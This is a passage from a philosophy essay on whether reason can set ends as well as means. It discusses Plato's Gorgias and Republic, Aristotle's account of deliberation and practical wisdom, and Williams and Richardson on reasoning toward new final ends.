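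Socrates' inquiry into what happiness is may or may not count as reasoning about means, depending on how he thinks virtue is related to happiness. He often compares virtues with crafts. According to *The Gorgias and Irwin's Socrates* (1982), Irwin takes this comparison to commit Socrates to the view that a virtue, like shoemaking, has a product wholly distinct from itself. Justice would then be a technique for producing happiness, and Hume would recognise reasoning about it as reasoning about causes. But if living justly is part of living happily, Socrates has to work out what the end consists in, which knowledge of causes will not tell him.

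### Callicles and the itch

Later in the *Gorgias*, Socrates and Callicles debate what the end consists in. Callicles thinks that the best life lets the appetites grow as large as possible and satisfies them. Socrates first answers with a picture of two men who own jars for wine, honey, milk and other things that are hard to get. One man's jars are sound, so he fills them and rests. The other man's jars leak, and he must refill them day and night or suffer terribly. Callicles is not persuaded. He says that the man with full jars no longer feels any pleasure and lives like a stone, since pleasure consists in having as much as possible flow in. This is a fair reply, because the picture makes constant refilling look miserable but gives no reason to prefer having full jars to filling them.

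Socrates then asks whether a man with an itch could live happily if he spent his whole life scratching as much as he liked. Callicles says he could. When Socrates moves on to sexual pleasures that Athenians considered disgraceful, Callicles asks Socrates if he isn't ashamed to mention them. Callicles still maintains that the pleasant and the good are the same, but says he does so to keep his position consistent.

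In the first of two arguments, Socrates says that doing well and doing badly are opposites, like health and disease in an eye, so nobody has both at once or loses both together. But a thirsty man who drinks feels the pain of thirst and the pleasure of drinking at the same time, and both stop when he has had enough. So pleasure cannot be the same as doing well, or pain the same as doing badly.

Callicles could have resisted this. "Doing well" describes how someone's life is going overall, while a pleasure is one item in it. If a woman breaks her leg on the day she hears her book has won a prize, something good and something bad have happened to her, and nobody finds that contradictory. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only good, can say the thirsty man is doing well if his pleasure outweighs his pain.

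The other argument is about cowards. Callicles admires brave and intelligent people and calls them good. He agrees that good people are good because good things are present in them. If pleasures are the good things, then whoever is enjoying himself is good. But cowards enjoy an enemy's retreat about as much as brave men do, or perhaps more, so cowards would be as good as brave men, or better.

This argument also depends on two senses of "good", because what is good *for* a man need not make him a good man. A strict hedonist would say that the coward and the brave man felt equal pleasure, and that courage is worth having when it brings more pleasure later. Callicles cannot say this, because he despises cowards however much they enjoy themselves. He gives way at 499b, claiming that he was joking and that of course he thinks some pleasures are better than others.

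So Callicles has to give up the claim that pleasure is the good, but only because of what else he values. Socrates would probably be content with that. He tells Polus earlier that he does not care how many respectable Athenians disagree with him, and that he will have achieved nothing unless he makes Polus his one witness. A Humean who demands coherence could also accept this refutation, since it rests on a conflict among Callicles' own attitudes. The man who wants only to scratch, and admires nobody for anything else, has no such conflict, and nothing Socrates says shows that he is irrational.

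For everyone else, the refutation changes what reason has to know. Once Callicles admits that some pleasures are bad, Socrates gets him to agree that people should choose pleasant things for the sake of good ones, and not the reverse. Clara's units of pleasure are no longer enough, because she also has to know which pleasures are worth having. Socrates compares this knowledge to medicine. He imagines a cook and a doctor competing before a jury of children over who knows more about food. The doctor starves because the cook knows what children like, even though only the doctor can explain what the food will do to them.

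### The divided soul

Plato's *Republic* gives up the idea that every desire depends on a belief about the good. In book 4, Socrates considers a thirsty man who refuses to drink. His thirst is simply for drink, not for good or healthy drink. Something in him urges him to drink, and something else, which comes from calculation, forbids it. Socrates holds that one thing cannot act in opposite ways towards the same object at the same time unless it does so with different parts, as an archer pushes the bow away with one hand and pulls it with the other. The man's soul must therefore have at least two parts, one that reasons and one that has appetites.

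Plato uses another story to introduce a third part of the soul, spirit, which feels anger and cares about honour. Leontius was walking up to Athens when he noticed some corpses by the place of execution. He wanted to look but was also disgusted with himself. He covered his face for a while, then ran up to the bodies, called his eyes "ye wretches" and told them to take their fill. His disgust belongs to spirit. Spirit is also different from reason, because small children are full of anger long before they can reason.

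Leontius seems to do what Socrates called impossible. In *Agency in Plato's Republic*, Bobonich discusses scholars who think that Leontius's appetite changed his reason's judgment, so that he believed looking was best when he looked. Bobonich replies that Leontius condemns his eyes even as he runs, and that spirit, which Plato describes as reason's natural ally, consistently opposes looking. If that is right, Clara may calculate correctly that she should go home and still stay. Reason then has to train and control the other parts of the soul as well as know what is good.

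Hume would say that only another impulse could have kept the thirsty man from drinking. Plato can agree, because he thinks reason has impulses of its own. In book 9 of the *Republic*, he gives each part of the soul its own desires and pleasures. Appetite wants food, drink, sex and the money that pays for them, spirit wants victory and reputation, and reason wants to know the truth. Kahn (1987), in *Plato's Theory of Desire*, goes further and says that reason in the *Republic* is itself a form of desire. On his reading, nothing could make us learn unless it also made us want to learn. Kahn argues that this desire for truth is ultimately also a desire for the good, so a part of the soul that knows what is best must also want it.

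Hume might reply that Plato is giving the name "reason" to a passion. His own list of calm passions includes a general appetite for good, and he could say that this appetite stopped the man from drinking. The two would still disagree about whether reasoning requires that appetite. Hume thinks a creature could reason perfectly well without it, while Kahn's Plato thinks it is part of being able to reason. It is harder to see why we should believe Plato. Perhaps nobody could learn much without some curiosity, but a curious person need not care about what is good. Plato connects curiosity with caring about the good through the Form of the Good, which he makes the source of all knowledge and all reality. Forms are unchanging realities, such as goodness itself, that we can grasp by thought but not by the senses. A reader who doesn't believe in the Form of the Good can accept that reason includes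 a desire for truth and still ask why it should include any other desire.

### Two ways for reason to rule

Plato says that reason should rule because it is wise and looks after the whole soul. Ober takes two models of what this could mean from John Cooper, another historian of ancient philosophy. On the weaker model, reason works out an overall plan of life by weighing how strongly a person wants each thing and how much of the others they would have to give up to get it. On the stronger model, reason determines what is good and how good it is, and the other desires take second place.

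Suppose a man wants wealth above all, wants reputation about half as much and has a slight interest in astronomy. On the weaker model, he takes these preferences as given and uses reason to find the career that best satisfies them. Decision theory treats a utility function in roughly the same way. On the stronger model, he also uses reason to judge what wealth, reputation and astronomy are worth, and he may conclude that he has ranked them backwards.

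The "oligarchic man" of book 8, whom Johnstone (2020) examines in *Plato on the Enslavement of Reason*, shows why Plato needs the stronger model. After false charges in court ruin his father, he is poor and frightened, and he devotes himself to money. He enthrones appetite in his soul and makes reason and spirit its slaves. He lets reason think only about how to turn a little money into more, and lets spirit admire only wealth and the wealthy. He works hard, saves, and holds back any appetite that would cost him money. He has a settled aim and an efficient plan, but reason does not rule in him, so its rule must require more than these.

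Defenders of the weaker model could answer that he neglects too many of his other wants. But in book 4 Plato requires reason to rule with knowledge of what benefits each part of the soul and the whole, and someone who balanced all his existing wants perfectly might still lack that knowledge.

Johnstone argues that the oligarchic man's reason still makes him want to do whatever he considers best overall, but appetite has settled that wealth is best. On this interpretation, an enslaved reason can still move him to act but can no longer decide for itself what is good. Johnstone rejects the "Humean" reading, on which an enslaved reason has no desires and only finds ways to satisfy appetite, as Hume thought everyone's reason does.

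Plato also argues that philosophers are better judges of lives than other people are. Money-makers, lovers of honour and philosophers each say that their own life is the most pleasant. A good judge needs experience, intelligence and skill in discussion. The philosopher has known the pleasures of gain since childhood and receives honour for what he achieves, but the others have never experienced the pleasure of understanding reality. Socrates concludes that we should believe the philosopher.

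The money-maker can fairly reply that the philosopher has handled money without caring much about it, and so may know as little about the joy of a great profit as the money-maker knows about geometry. Even if the argument works, it shows only which life is most pleasant. Hume could treat that as a factual discovery, like the severity of Clara's hangover, and say that someone who still preferred money was not irrational.

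Ober points out that Plato calculates the philosopher to be 729 times happier than the tyrant. This calculation requires a scale of happiness that applies to both men, which utilities in decision theory do not provide.

### Can appetite work out means?

If practical rationality consists only in choosing means to ends, then only the reasoning part of Plato's soul ought to be able to choose them. Hendrik Lorenz thinks that this is Plato's view. Bobonich reports that Lorenz relies on Plato's description of appetite as "unreasoning", and on Plato's never saying outright that appetite recognises money as a means. Bobonich thinks that appetite can work out means for itself. In book 9, Plato calls appetite money-loving because money is the chief way to satisfy its other desires.

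Johnstone doubts that this passage proves so much, because appetite might come to like money simply from repeatedly enjoying what money buys. Bobonich answers that such habits form slowly, but a man may want to cheat on his taxes as soon as he hears that it works.

Lorenz and Bobonich also disagree about a smoker who has decided to give up. She believes that it is best not to smoke, but she feels a pull towards the corner shop. If that pull came from her reason, her reason would be divided against itself. Lorenz suggests that appetite gets from reason a picture of the whole sequence, from walking to the shop to lighting the cigarette, but desires only the smoking. Bobonich asks why she would then stay at home if she learned that the shop was shut. She may also remember flying across the country and buying cigarettes at an airport. An appetite with no idea of means would have no basis for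 choosing the corner shop over the flight.

Lorenz could reply that an appetite that borrows reason's judgements could also borrow the judgement that the shop is shut. But the appetite would then be acting on the information that one route leads to cigarettes and another does not, which is very close to understanding the means to an end, so Bobonich seems to have the better case.

He concludes that reason differs from the other parts of the soul in its ability to think about things beyond the senses, such as numbers and goodness, and in its love of truth and concern for the good of the whole soul. Skill with means does not distinguish it. On this view, rationality is rare. In book 4 Glaucon remarks that some people never acquire reason and most acquire it late, and Socrates warmly agrees. A person could have consistent preferences and pursue them cleverly all her life without being rational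 in this sense.

Bobonich thinks that reason can persuade appetite. Plato criticises the oligarchic man for holding down his bad desires by force and fear instead of persuading them, which would be pointless if nobody could persuade an appetite. Reason might convince appetite, for example, that a smaller meal is healthier, or that a moderate pleasure will be more pleasant in the long run. Appetite then wants something new as a way to get what it already wanted, as Hume would expect. On Bobonich's reading, appetite can even form a simple idea of its own good, based largely on pleasure. But it never fully learns why the pleasures that reason recommends are good, because only reason can grasp the things beyond the senses that explain this.

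## Does Aristotle let reason choose ends?

Aristotle, Plato's pupil, agreed with him that living well requires knowing what is good, but did not think this meant knowing the Form of the Good. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BCE), he objects that honour, wisdom and pleasure are good in different ways, so no single Form can explain why all three are good. He also doubts that seeing the Form would make a weaver or a carpenter better at their work. He is looking for a good that human beings can achieve by acting.

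Aristotle is less clear about how people come to know this good. Some of his remarks sound like Hume's. He says that we deliberate about how to reach our ends, not about the ends themselves, and that good character gives us the right goal while reason works out how to get there. These remarks may explain why Kolnai attributed the instrumental view to him. But Aristotle also says that nobody with a bad goal can be wise about action, and argues at length about what the human goal is.

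### Deliberation and wish

In the third book (III.3), Aristotle says that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. Each takes his end for granted and looks for ways to bring it about. If there are several, he looks for the easiest and best. If there is only one, he asks how to bring that about, and continues until he reaches something he can do himself. A doctor might reason that his patient needs warmth, that a blanket would keep her warm, and that there is one in the cupboard. He then fetches it, so the last step he thinks of is the first one he takes. Aristotle compares this to working backwards from a figure in geometry. If a step turns out to be impossible, perhaps because it needs money the doctor can't get, he gives up the search.

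The doctor can reason about whether to pursue healing, even though he takes that end for granted while he is treating someone. He may once have deliberated about whether to go into medicine, and he can deliberate at home about whether to give it up. When he was choosing a career, healing was a possible means to something else he wanted, such as a useful life. The claim that we don't deliberate about ends fully applies only to an end that serves no further end, because we deliberate about an end by asking whether it serves a further one.

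Aristotle calls the desire for an end "wish", and in the next chapter he asks whether people wish for what is good or for what seems good to them. Socrates took the first view when he told Polus that a tyrant who harms himself does not do what he wants. Aristotle objects that a man who chooses badly would then not be wishing for the thing he wishes for. Protagoras could accept the second view, but it implies that nothing is by nature worth wishing for, since different and even contrary things seem good to different people.

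Aristotle's solution is that each person wishes for what seems good to him, but what is truly worth wishing for is what seems good to a good person. He compares this to how things taste to healthy and sick people. Plato's Protagoras had denied that the sick man's taste is mistaken, but Aristotle thinks the healthy man is right. He makes the good man, rather than any man, the "norm and measure" of what is worth having. On this account, Archelaus did wish for the throne of Macedonia, but he was wrong to think it worth what he did to get it.

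### Cleverness and practical wisdom

The sixth book is about the excellences of reason, especially *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. According to Aristotle, people have it if they deliberate well about the good life in general, not only about something narrower such as health or strength. His example is the Athenian statesman Pericles. Practical wisdom takes experience, so a boy can be good at mathematics but can't be practically wise. Someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome will do an invalid more good than someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest but not which meats are light.

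Parts of Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* come close to Hume. "Intellect itself, however, moves nothing", Aristotle writes in VI.2, making an exception only for thought that aims at an end. In VI.12 he says that virtue sets the right target and practical wisdom gets the means right. By virtue he means virtue of character, such as courage or generosity, which people acquire by practising it from childhood. He repeats this division at the end of VI.13.

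But practical wisdom is more than skill in finding means. Aristotle calls that skill cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal a person has set himself. We praise it if the goal is noble, and otherwise it is mere cunning. Aristotle says in VI.9 that a bad man who calculates well will get what he set out to get, but "he will have got for himself a great evil". Archelaus was clever but not practically wise, because Aristotle thinks that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

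The rule of maximising expected utility describes cleverness rather well. Given Archelaus's utilities and a good chance of success, he maximises expected utility by committing the murders. The rule would describe practical wisdom only if the utilities measured how good the outcomes are instead of how much Archelaus wants them. This is roughly the theory that the contemporary philosopher Ralph Wedgwood calls neo-Aristotelian.

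Aristotle thinks only a good person can be wise. Practical reasoning starts from a premise of the form "since the end, or what is best, is such and such", and only a good person sees which such premise is true. Bad habits deceive people about it. Pleasure and pain, he says, distort judgements about what to do, but not every judgement. A glutton can still judge correctly whether the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but he no longer sees why he should eat less.

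A good choice therefore needs both true reasoning and right desire, and the desire must be for what the reasoning affirms. In VI.2 Aristotle says that pursuit and avoidance are to desire what affirmation and denial are to thought. Hume would reject the comparison, because he thought desires cannot be true or false.

### An argument about the highest end

In the first book Aristotle reasons about the highest end himself. Nearly everyone agrees, he says, that it is *eudaimonia*, or happiness, but they disagree about what happiness is, and the same man may think it is health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor. The highest end must be something we want for itself and never for the sake of anything else. It must also be enough on its own to make a life desirable and lacking in nothing. Happiness meets both conditions. We would want honour, pleasure and virtue even if nothing came of them,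 but we also want them because we think they will make us happy.

None of this settles what happiness is, so Aristotle adds what scholars call the function argument:

1. If something has a function, its good lies in performing that function well, as a flute-player's good lies in playing well.
2. Human beings have a function.
3. Their function must be peculiar to them, so it cannot be growth, which plants share, or perception, which animals share.
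4. What remains is an active life of the part of the soul that has reason.
5. To perform a function well is to perform it with the appropriate virtue, or excellence.
6. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

Aristotle supports the second step mostly with questions. He asks whether a carpenter and a tanner can have functions while man has none, and whether each eye, hand and foot can have one while the whole person does not. This support is weak because carpenters have a function only in so far as people want things made of wood. It is also unclear why our function has to be unique to us. The most doubtful step is from what makes someone a good human being to what is good *for* that human being. A good lyre-player may still be miserable. Socrates relied on a similar ambiguity when he argued with Callicles about cowards, and Aristotle's argument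 does not resolve the doubt about whether a virtuous life is good for the person who lives it.

Still, it is an argument about a final end, and Aristotle expects it to be useful. He says people who know the chief good are more likely to hit it, like archers with a mark to aim at. He also calls the result an outline that others can fill in.

### Character sets the goal

Julius Walter proposed in 1874 that Aristotle gives reason no part in finding good ends, and Eduard Zeller developed the idea. According to Hämäläinen's *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value*, most scholars then returned to an older view, held by the second-century commentator Aspasius, that reason is needed to tell which ends are good. Jessica Moss's *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011) revived the nineteenth-century reading in a new form.

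Gao (2021), in *Aristotle on the Role of Practical Intellect in Determining the Ends*, reduces Moss's argument to two premises. The first is that a person has virtue of character if and only if she has formed the right habits. The second is that these habits alone determine which ends a virtuous person pursues. It follows that virtue of character determines those ends without help from reason. On Moss's view, forming habits trains the part of the soul Aristotle calls non-rational, which includes the appetites and emotions.

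Sapkota (2016), in *Aristotle on Practical Wisdom and the End of Action*, explains how a non-rational state could supply a goal. Suppose a girl's parents often get her to share her things, and she comes to enjoy it. After many occasions, she has a general impression of generous action as something good. Reason then puts this impression into concepts, so that she can use it as a premise when she deliberates. According to Hämäläinen, Moss attributes the impression to imagination, which uses memories of past pleasure to present an end as pleasant. Moss also compares character with the intuitive reason that grasps the starting points of a science. The girl comes to value generosity without arguing herself into it, just as a geometer grasps first principles without proving them.

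This still gives reason a larger role than Hume does. Sapkota notes that for Moss the things that lead to a goal include more than its causes. If a woman wants to act generously, she has to use reason to work out what would be generous in this case, neither too little nor too much. On Hume's view, she could use reason to predict the effect of a £50 gift, but she would have to judge by feeling whether it was generous.

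The function argument is awkward for Moss. Sapkota points out that it concludes that the human good is an excellence of the rational part of the soul. If non-rational habits make our goals right, then having the right goals does not belong to that excellence, which would be a strange view for Aristotle to hold. Moss could answer that Aristotle counts the part that obeys reason as rational in a sense. But for that part to obey, reason must give it some direction, and on her reading reason has no goal of its own to offer. The mere fact that Aristotle argues for an end is less of a problem for her. He says that only people with a good upbringing can profit from lectures on ethics, since their habits have given them the starting points, so he may be explaining to decent people what they already aim at.

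### What good habits leave out

Gao argues that good habits are only the first stage of virtue. Aristotle compares a student's habits to soil prepared for a seed, and he says the purpose of his inquiry is to make people good. If good habits had already made his listeners virtuous, they would not have needed his lectures. Gao thinks that people with only good habits know that certain acts are noble but not why, and that they have to reason about this before they fully have the right end.

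Gao thinks this reasoning is partly induction, in which we reach a general truth from particular cases. Suppose a woman's parents taught her to give money to anyone who asks. She finds that a loan to her cousin paid for his gambling, that an expensive present embarrassed a friend, and that an hour spent helping a neighbour with a form did more good than either. She concludes that generosity means giving people what they need in a way they can accept. She may then change her mind about some other gifts she was proud of, or find a case that makes her revise her definition. She still aims to be generous, but she now has a different idea of what generosity is.

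Moss relies on a sentence in which Aristotle says that nature fits us to receive the virtues and habit makes us perfect. Gao replies that the sentence describes how young people begin to acquire virtue, and that elsewhere Aristotle also gives teaching a part. In VI.13, Aristotle also distinguishes strict virtue from natural virtue, such as the courage that some children and animals have from birth. Natural virtue without reason does harm, just as a strong body without sight may fall badly. Strict virtue includes right reason rather than merely agreeing with it.

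The comparison with the strong body suits Moss better than Gao might like, because a strong man who cannot see may still know where he wants to go and need sight only to avoid obstacles. Moss can say that reason is present in strict virtue because a virtuous person also has to work out what her goal requires of her. She could likewise describe the woman with the gambling cousin as someone who always aimed at generosity and has become better at recognising it. The two sides disagree less here than they seem to. In a footnote, Sapkota admits to agreeing quite closely with Moss about what habit provides, and to differing from her mainly in using "end" for something more definite.

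Aristotle says that a weak-willed man, who knows he should not have another drink and has it anyway, still has the right starting point. But the man isn't virtuous, so virtue can't be necessary for having the right goal. Sapkota thinks that Moss would have to say the weak-willed man grasps the goal incompletely, and would then have to admit that habit alone gives only an incomplete grasp. The second step does not follow, because better habits might be all that he lacks. Everyone who interprets Aristotle also needs some distinction like this between complete and incomplete grasp, since Aristotle also says that the end is evident only to a good man.

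### Deciding what would count as a good life

The word "means" in English translations of III.3 translates a Greek phrase closer to "the things toward the end". In *Aristotle on the Role of Intellect in Virtue*, Sorabji (1980) points out that the preposition *pros* ("toward") need only mean "related to". He adds that Aristotle seems to distinguish choosing a means from choosing the manner of doing something, much as choosing a tool differs from choosing how to use it. If "toward" is this broad, it can also cover what an end consists in, so the measures that make up a sonata would count as things toward the sonata.

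Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, defends a reading of this kind. He starts from Aristotle's remark that people's choices reveal their characters better than their actions do. If people chose only the means to an agreed end, their choices would mostly reveal how well they knew which means would work. Wiggins thinks the remark makes sense only if people also choose between different specifications of the human end, or different ideas of what a good life is. A self-indulgent man's choices then show his mistaken idea of such a life.

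Suppose Greta has retired from nursing at sixty and wants to live well. She can't look for means yet, because she doesn't know what living well would be for her. At first she thinks a good life would be rest and travel. After six months she is restless, and she notices that the people she envies are all busy with something. She remembers how much she enjoyed training the younger nurses. She wonders whether she only enjoyed being looked up to, which she thinks would be a poor thing to build a life on, and decides she would have enjoyed it almost as much if nobody had thanked her. She concludes a good life for her would include teaching and time with her friends. She can now ask about means, as Aristotle's doctor does, such as whether she needs a certificate and which college takes volunteers.

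The certificate will help bring about the life Greta wants, but teaching will be part of that life. According to Wiggins's proposal, she has been deliberating from the start, and Aristotle's claim that nobody deliberates about ends means only that she never asked whether to live well. Terence Irwin, whom Sapkota quotes, similarly says that when we deliberate about what promotes happiness, we discover what happiness consists of and so form a more precise conception of it.

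Hume could describe much of Greta's thinking as a series of discoveries about what pleases her. He would say that her thought that admiration is a poor thing to live for comes from a further feeling. Moss might say that Greta's upbringing made certain things strike her as worth having. If her parents had taught her to despise useful work, she could have thought just as carefully and ended up on a cruise ship. Wiggins can accept this, because Greta can deliberate about what a good life consists in even if she needs a certain character to do it well.

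Wiggins's reading fits the wording of III.3, and what Aristotle says about choice and character, better than it fits the chapter's examples. Those examples are mostly about causes. Aristotle imagines people looking for whatever will produce the end most easily, or for instruments and ways to use them. He doesn't describe a doctor who asks what would count as health for a man of ninety.

The proposal also leaves Greta without a common measure for the parts of her good life. If her friends move to Spain, she will have to choose between them and her pupils, and she can't ask which would produce more of some further thing. A decision theorist would want her to have fixed weights for both. Hacker-Wright (2023), in *Practical Wisdom, Extended Rationality, and Human Agency*, finds the demand for fully worked-out weights implausible, and thinks that people can reflect on their lives as a whole and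 direct them towards good ends without such weights. Aristotle would probably agree, since he thought ethics allows only rough answers and that a wise person has to look at the particular case.

### Carrying out a decision

Piñeros Glasscock (2019), in *Reason in Action in Aristotle*, asks why Aristotle mentions the division of labour in VI.12. The chapter begins with a puzzle about whether practical wisdom is any use. Good people already do what is right, and everyone else could take a wise person's advice, as most of us follow our doctor's orders without learning medicine. If practical wisdom only found the means to good ends, the puzzle would remain, because we could get the means from an adviser.

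Piñeros Glasscock imagines a woman whose brother and his wife have both been out of work for months. He is proud and will probably refuse help. She decides to offer him money but has not decided how. When she brings the subject up at his house, she sees from his reaction that she had better take him out to lunch first. An adviser could have told her to offer the money, but not how to respond to his reaction.

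That can't be the whole answer, as Piñeros Glasscock recognises, because a surgeon also needs skill to carry out a decision to operate. More importantly, a generous act has to express an understanding of why it is worth doing. Someone who perfectly imitates the sounds of a Spanish conversation is not speaking Spanish. Similarly, someone who gives money because she was told to, or because she is afraid of gossip, does what a generous person would do but does not act generously. A pill, by contrast, works whether or not the patient understands it, so he can leave the medical knowledge to his doctor.

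On this reading, reason operates in the conversation over lunch as well as in the planning, and it helps to set the goal. When Aristotle says that virtue makes the goal right, he need not mean that virtue does so alone. A few lines later he says that virtue makes the *choice* right, although he defines choice as the outcome of deliberation and says at the end of VI.13 that no choice is right without practical wisdom. This seems to be the best argument against taking the division literally. Sapkota adds that Aristotle supposes, for the sake of the puzzle, that someone could be good without practical wisdom, and then denies it.

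*Does Practical Wisdom Solve the Moral Knowledge-Action Gap?* disputes the view that practical wisdom extends to action. It argues that for Aristotle, practical wisdom ends in a decision, which a person may or may not carry out. Aristotle also says that a clever man can be weak-willed, which is surprising if cleverness is the ability to carry out decisions. Piñeros Glasscock suggests that such a man may abandon his decision too soon, or use his cleverness to get what his appetite wants. The second suggestion seems right about a man who has decided to end an affair but skillfully plans his next visit to his lover.

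Piñeros Glasscock concludes that it is a mistake to ask whether Aristotle is on Hume's side. Hume and his opponents both assume that reason works only on what is in the mind, and that action follows from the resulting beliefs and desires. For Aristotle, a clockmaker's skilful repair of a watch is itself an exercise of reason. This is a real difference, but we can still ask whether reason had any part in making the woman want to help her brother, however much reason there is in the way she talks to him.

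### The lines that are hardest to explain away

The hardest passage for the view that Aristotle lets reason choose ends is in the *Eudemian Ethics*, his other main work on ethics. He asks whether virtue makes the goal right or the things toward the goal. In the translation that Sapkota takes from Moss, he answers that it is the goal, "because there is no syllogizing or logos about this". A syllogism is a deduction from premises, and *logos* can mean reasoning in general. Gao's account can explain why there is no syllogizing about the goal. Aristotle says in *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.3 that we reach the starting points of syllogisms by induction, so we can reach something by reason without deducing it. The word *logos* is harder to explain, and those who think reason chooses ends have to take it in a narrow sense.

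Moss also faces difficulties in the sixth book. In VI.9 Aristotle writes that good deliberation is correct about what leads to the end "of which practical wisdom is the true apprehension". The English suggests that practical wisdom apprehends the end, but Hämäläinen notes that the Greek also allows "which" to refer to what leads to the end. Hämäläinen prefers this second reading despite thinking that we need reason to recognise good ends. The line therefore cannot settle whether practical wisdom apprehends the end.

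VI.11 counts more heavily against Moss. Aristotle says that particular facts are the starting points for apprehending the end, because we reach general truths from particular ones. We must perceive these facts, and he calls this perception "intuitive reason". He adds that experience gives older people an eye for them. Moss's comparison with geometry put character in the place of intuitive reason, but here Aristotle seems to say that practical thinking has an intuitive reason of its own. She could stress that he also calls it perception, which animals have too. But he attributes it to people who have reached "years of reason", a stage that animals don't reach even with good training.

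The difficulty may come from expecting the same answer for every goal. *Commentary on Pearson* defends what it calls the Combo interpretation, on which reason specifies some of our goals, desire specifies others, and some come from both. The evidence for a joint role is strongest for the goals of a fully virtuous person. Her habits made generosity attractive to her before she could have defended it, and she has come to a truer idea of generosity by thinking about particular cases. There is no evidence in these texts that reason could have given her the goal without the habits.

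### Goals that are right and wrong

Even if Moss is correct on every point, Aristotle does not hold Hume's view of ends. Hume would call a calm wish for revenge neither reasonable nor unreasonable, but on Moss's reading, Aristotle would say that bad habits have made revenge look good to the man who wants it, and that he is mistaken. When Aristotle says that virtue makes the goal *right*, he implies that a goal can be wrong in itself, rather than because of a false belief about whether it exists or how to get it.

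Hume also condemns some of the things that people want, by appeal to the feelings we have when we take a general point of view. He and Aristotle differ over what makes such a condemnation correct. Aristotle thinks a good man differs from others most in "seeing the truth in each class of things". The good man can be a measure of what is good only because he sees it accurately, as a healthy man can tell what honey tastes like. His approval or disapproval does not make generosity good or revenge bad.

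This makes it hard to tell who the good man is. If only good people see the right end, the avenger has no way to check his own view of it, and he will think his critics are the ones who are mistaken. The function argument was supposed to give a standard that does not depend on anyone's taste. But Aristotle says that people who live by their passions do not benefit from such arguments, and in a passage Gao quotes, he adds that passion yields to force and not to argument. So, for Aristotle, someone can be wrong about an end without being open to persuasion about it.

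On Moss's reading, Aristotle would judge the avenger much as Dora judged the man who wanted to ruin his health. The avenger is badly mistaken about what is worth wanting, but his reasoning contains no error. If reason helps form our ends, his reason is also at fault, although Aristotle would not expect an argument to correct it.

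## Can reasoning give someone a new final end?

Greta, the retired nurse, reasoned her way to a fuller idea of a good life, but she had wanted to live well from the start. It is harder to see how anyone could reason their way to a final end they did not already have in some form. People do acquire new ends when they fall in love, find a religion or start to care about a forest, but they may not do so by reasoning well. Gorgias, for example, thought a speech could give Helen a new end as a drug might. The question is whether good reasoning can ever give someone a new final end.

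Bernard Williams, Henry Richardson, David Schmidtz and Agnes Callard each describe a way in which thinking can change what a person wants. A Humean can reply to all of them that the person already wanted something when she began. Sinhababu (2009) turns this reply into the principle that reasoning can change a desire only with the help of an existing one. If reasoning could do this alone, Sinhababu suggests, reason would look like the master of the passions. But this principle is weaker than the instrumental view, because it requires reasoning to start from a desire but leaves open whether the result has to serve that desire.

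### Deliberating from existing motives

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams argues that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve some motive she has, or could reach by deliberating from the motives she has. He counts loyalties, projects and habits of emotional reaction among these motives, as well as ordinary desires. Deliberation, for him, includes working out how to satisfy two desires at different times, deciding which of two conflicting desires matters more, and settling what would make an evening entertaining. It also includes imagining something more concretely, which may destroy a person's desire for it or give her a desire she has never had.

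Suppose Ines has planned for years to retire alone to a cottage on an island and has never thought about fostering children. A friend who fosters tells her about a boy who hides bread under his pillow because he isn't sure there will be breakfast. Ines pictures him in her spare room. She also pictures the island in February and can't think what she would do there all day. A month later she has lost interest in the cottage and wants to look after a child like that boy, for the child's sake.

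The Humean will say that Ines was already the sort of person who is moved by a frightened child. No doubt she was, and this explains why the story affected her. But she hadn't been looking for a chance to be moved by children, so fostering doesn't serve an end she had before. If the Humean counts any tendency to come to want something as a desire, the reply gives no support to the instrumental view, because it can never be false: everyone who acquires an end must have had some tendency to acquire it.

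Williams holds a broader version of that view. He thinks we can define kinds of rationality that go beyond matching means to ends, but none that makes an action rational regardless of the agent's existing motives. He defends this limit with a story by Henry James, in which Owen Wingrave's family insist that there is a reason for him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. If the reason is supposed to apply to him anyway, Williams calls it an external reason.

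Williams argues against external reasons on the grounds that a reason must be able to explain what someone does. The family tradition can't explain anything Owen does while he doesn't care about it, so he would first have to come to believe that it is a reason. A rousing speech might persuade him, but a defender of external reasons needs Owen to reach the belief by deliberating correctly. Williams thinks Owen has nothing to deliberate from except the motives he already has, and if those could lead him to the belief, he had an internal reason all along.

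The last step assumes that all deliberation must start from a motive, which believers in external reasons deny. *Normativity and the Will*, a review of essays by R. Jay Wallace, makes the related point that even if moral requirements must be able to motivate the people who recognise them, the Humean conclusion follows only if all motivation ultimately comes from desires that reason does not guide.

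Williams also admits that there are "no fixed boundaries" between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. He considers this a merit, since practical reasoning is imaginative and a theory should not make it look tidier than it is. But suppose Owen spends a winter reading his grandfather's letters and comes to care about the tradition. Williams could say that Owen had a reason to enlist all along, or that he underwent a conversion that reasoning could not have produced. Without a fixed boundary between reasoning and conversion, it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample to Williams's view.

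### Making ends fit together

Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, accepts that reasons for action must be connected with motives, and says he therefore cannot simply dismiss the Humean. In *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book, Garver sets out the three objections Richardson tries to answer. The first is that people deliberate *from* ends, so they can't deliberate about them. The second is that people can't choose rationally between conflicting ends without a common measure. The third is that justification has to stop somewhere, so an ultimate end must be beyond the reach of reasoning.

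All three objections are easier to answer if a person's ends do not form a pyramid. In *Practical coherence*, another chapter of the book, Richardson argues that commitments can support one another, and that if any are secure starting points, they are probably specific ones scattered among the rest. A person can then question one end while holding most of the others steady, and later question those in the same way. According to the abstract of his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, the standard is the best fit among all of one's ends.

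Laura edits the newspaper in her home town. She values printing the truth and being loyal to the town, each for its own sake. When she learns that the tannery is poisoning the river, the mayor tells her that a loyal editor would protect the town's good name. Laura reflects that she would not thank a friend who hid an illness from her, and that she has always loved the people in the town more than its reputation. She decides that loyalty requires her to tell them. She then realizes that nobody asked the townspeople about the tannery. She has never taken an interest in local democracy, but she comes to think that people she respects enough to tell the truth should also run their own affairs. From then on she wants this for its own sake.

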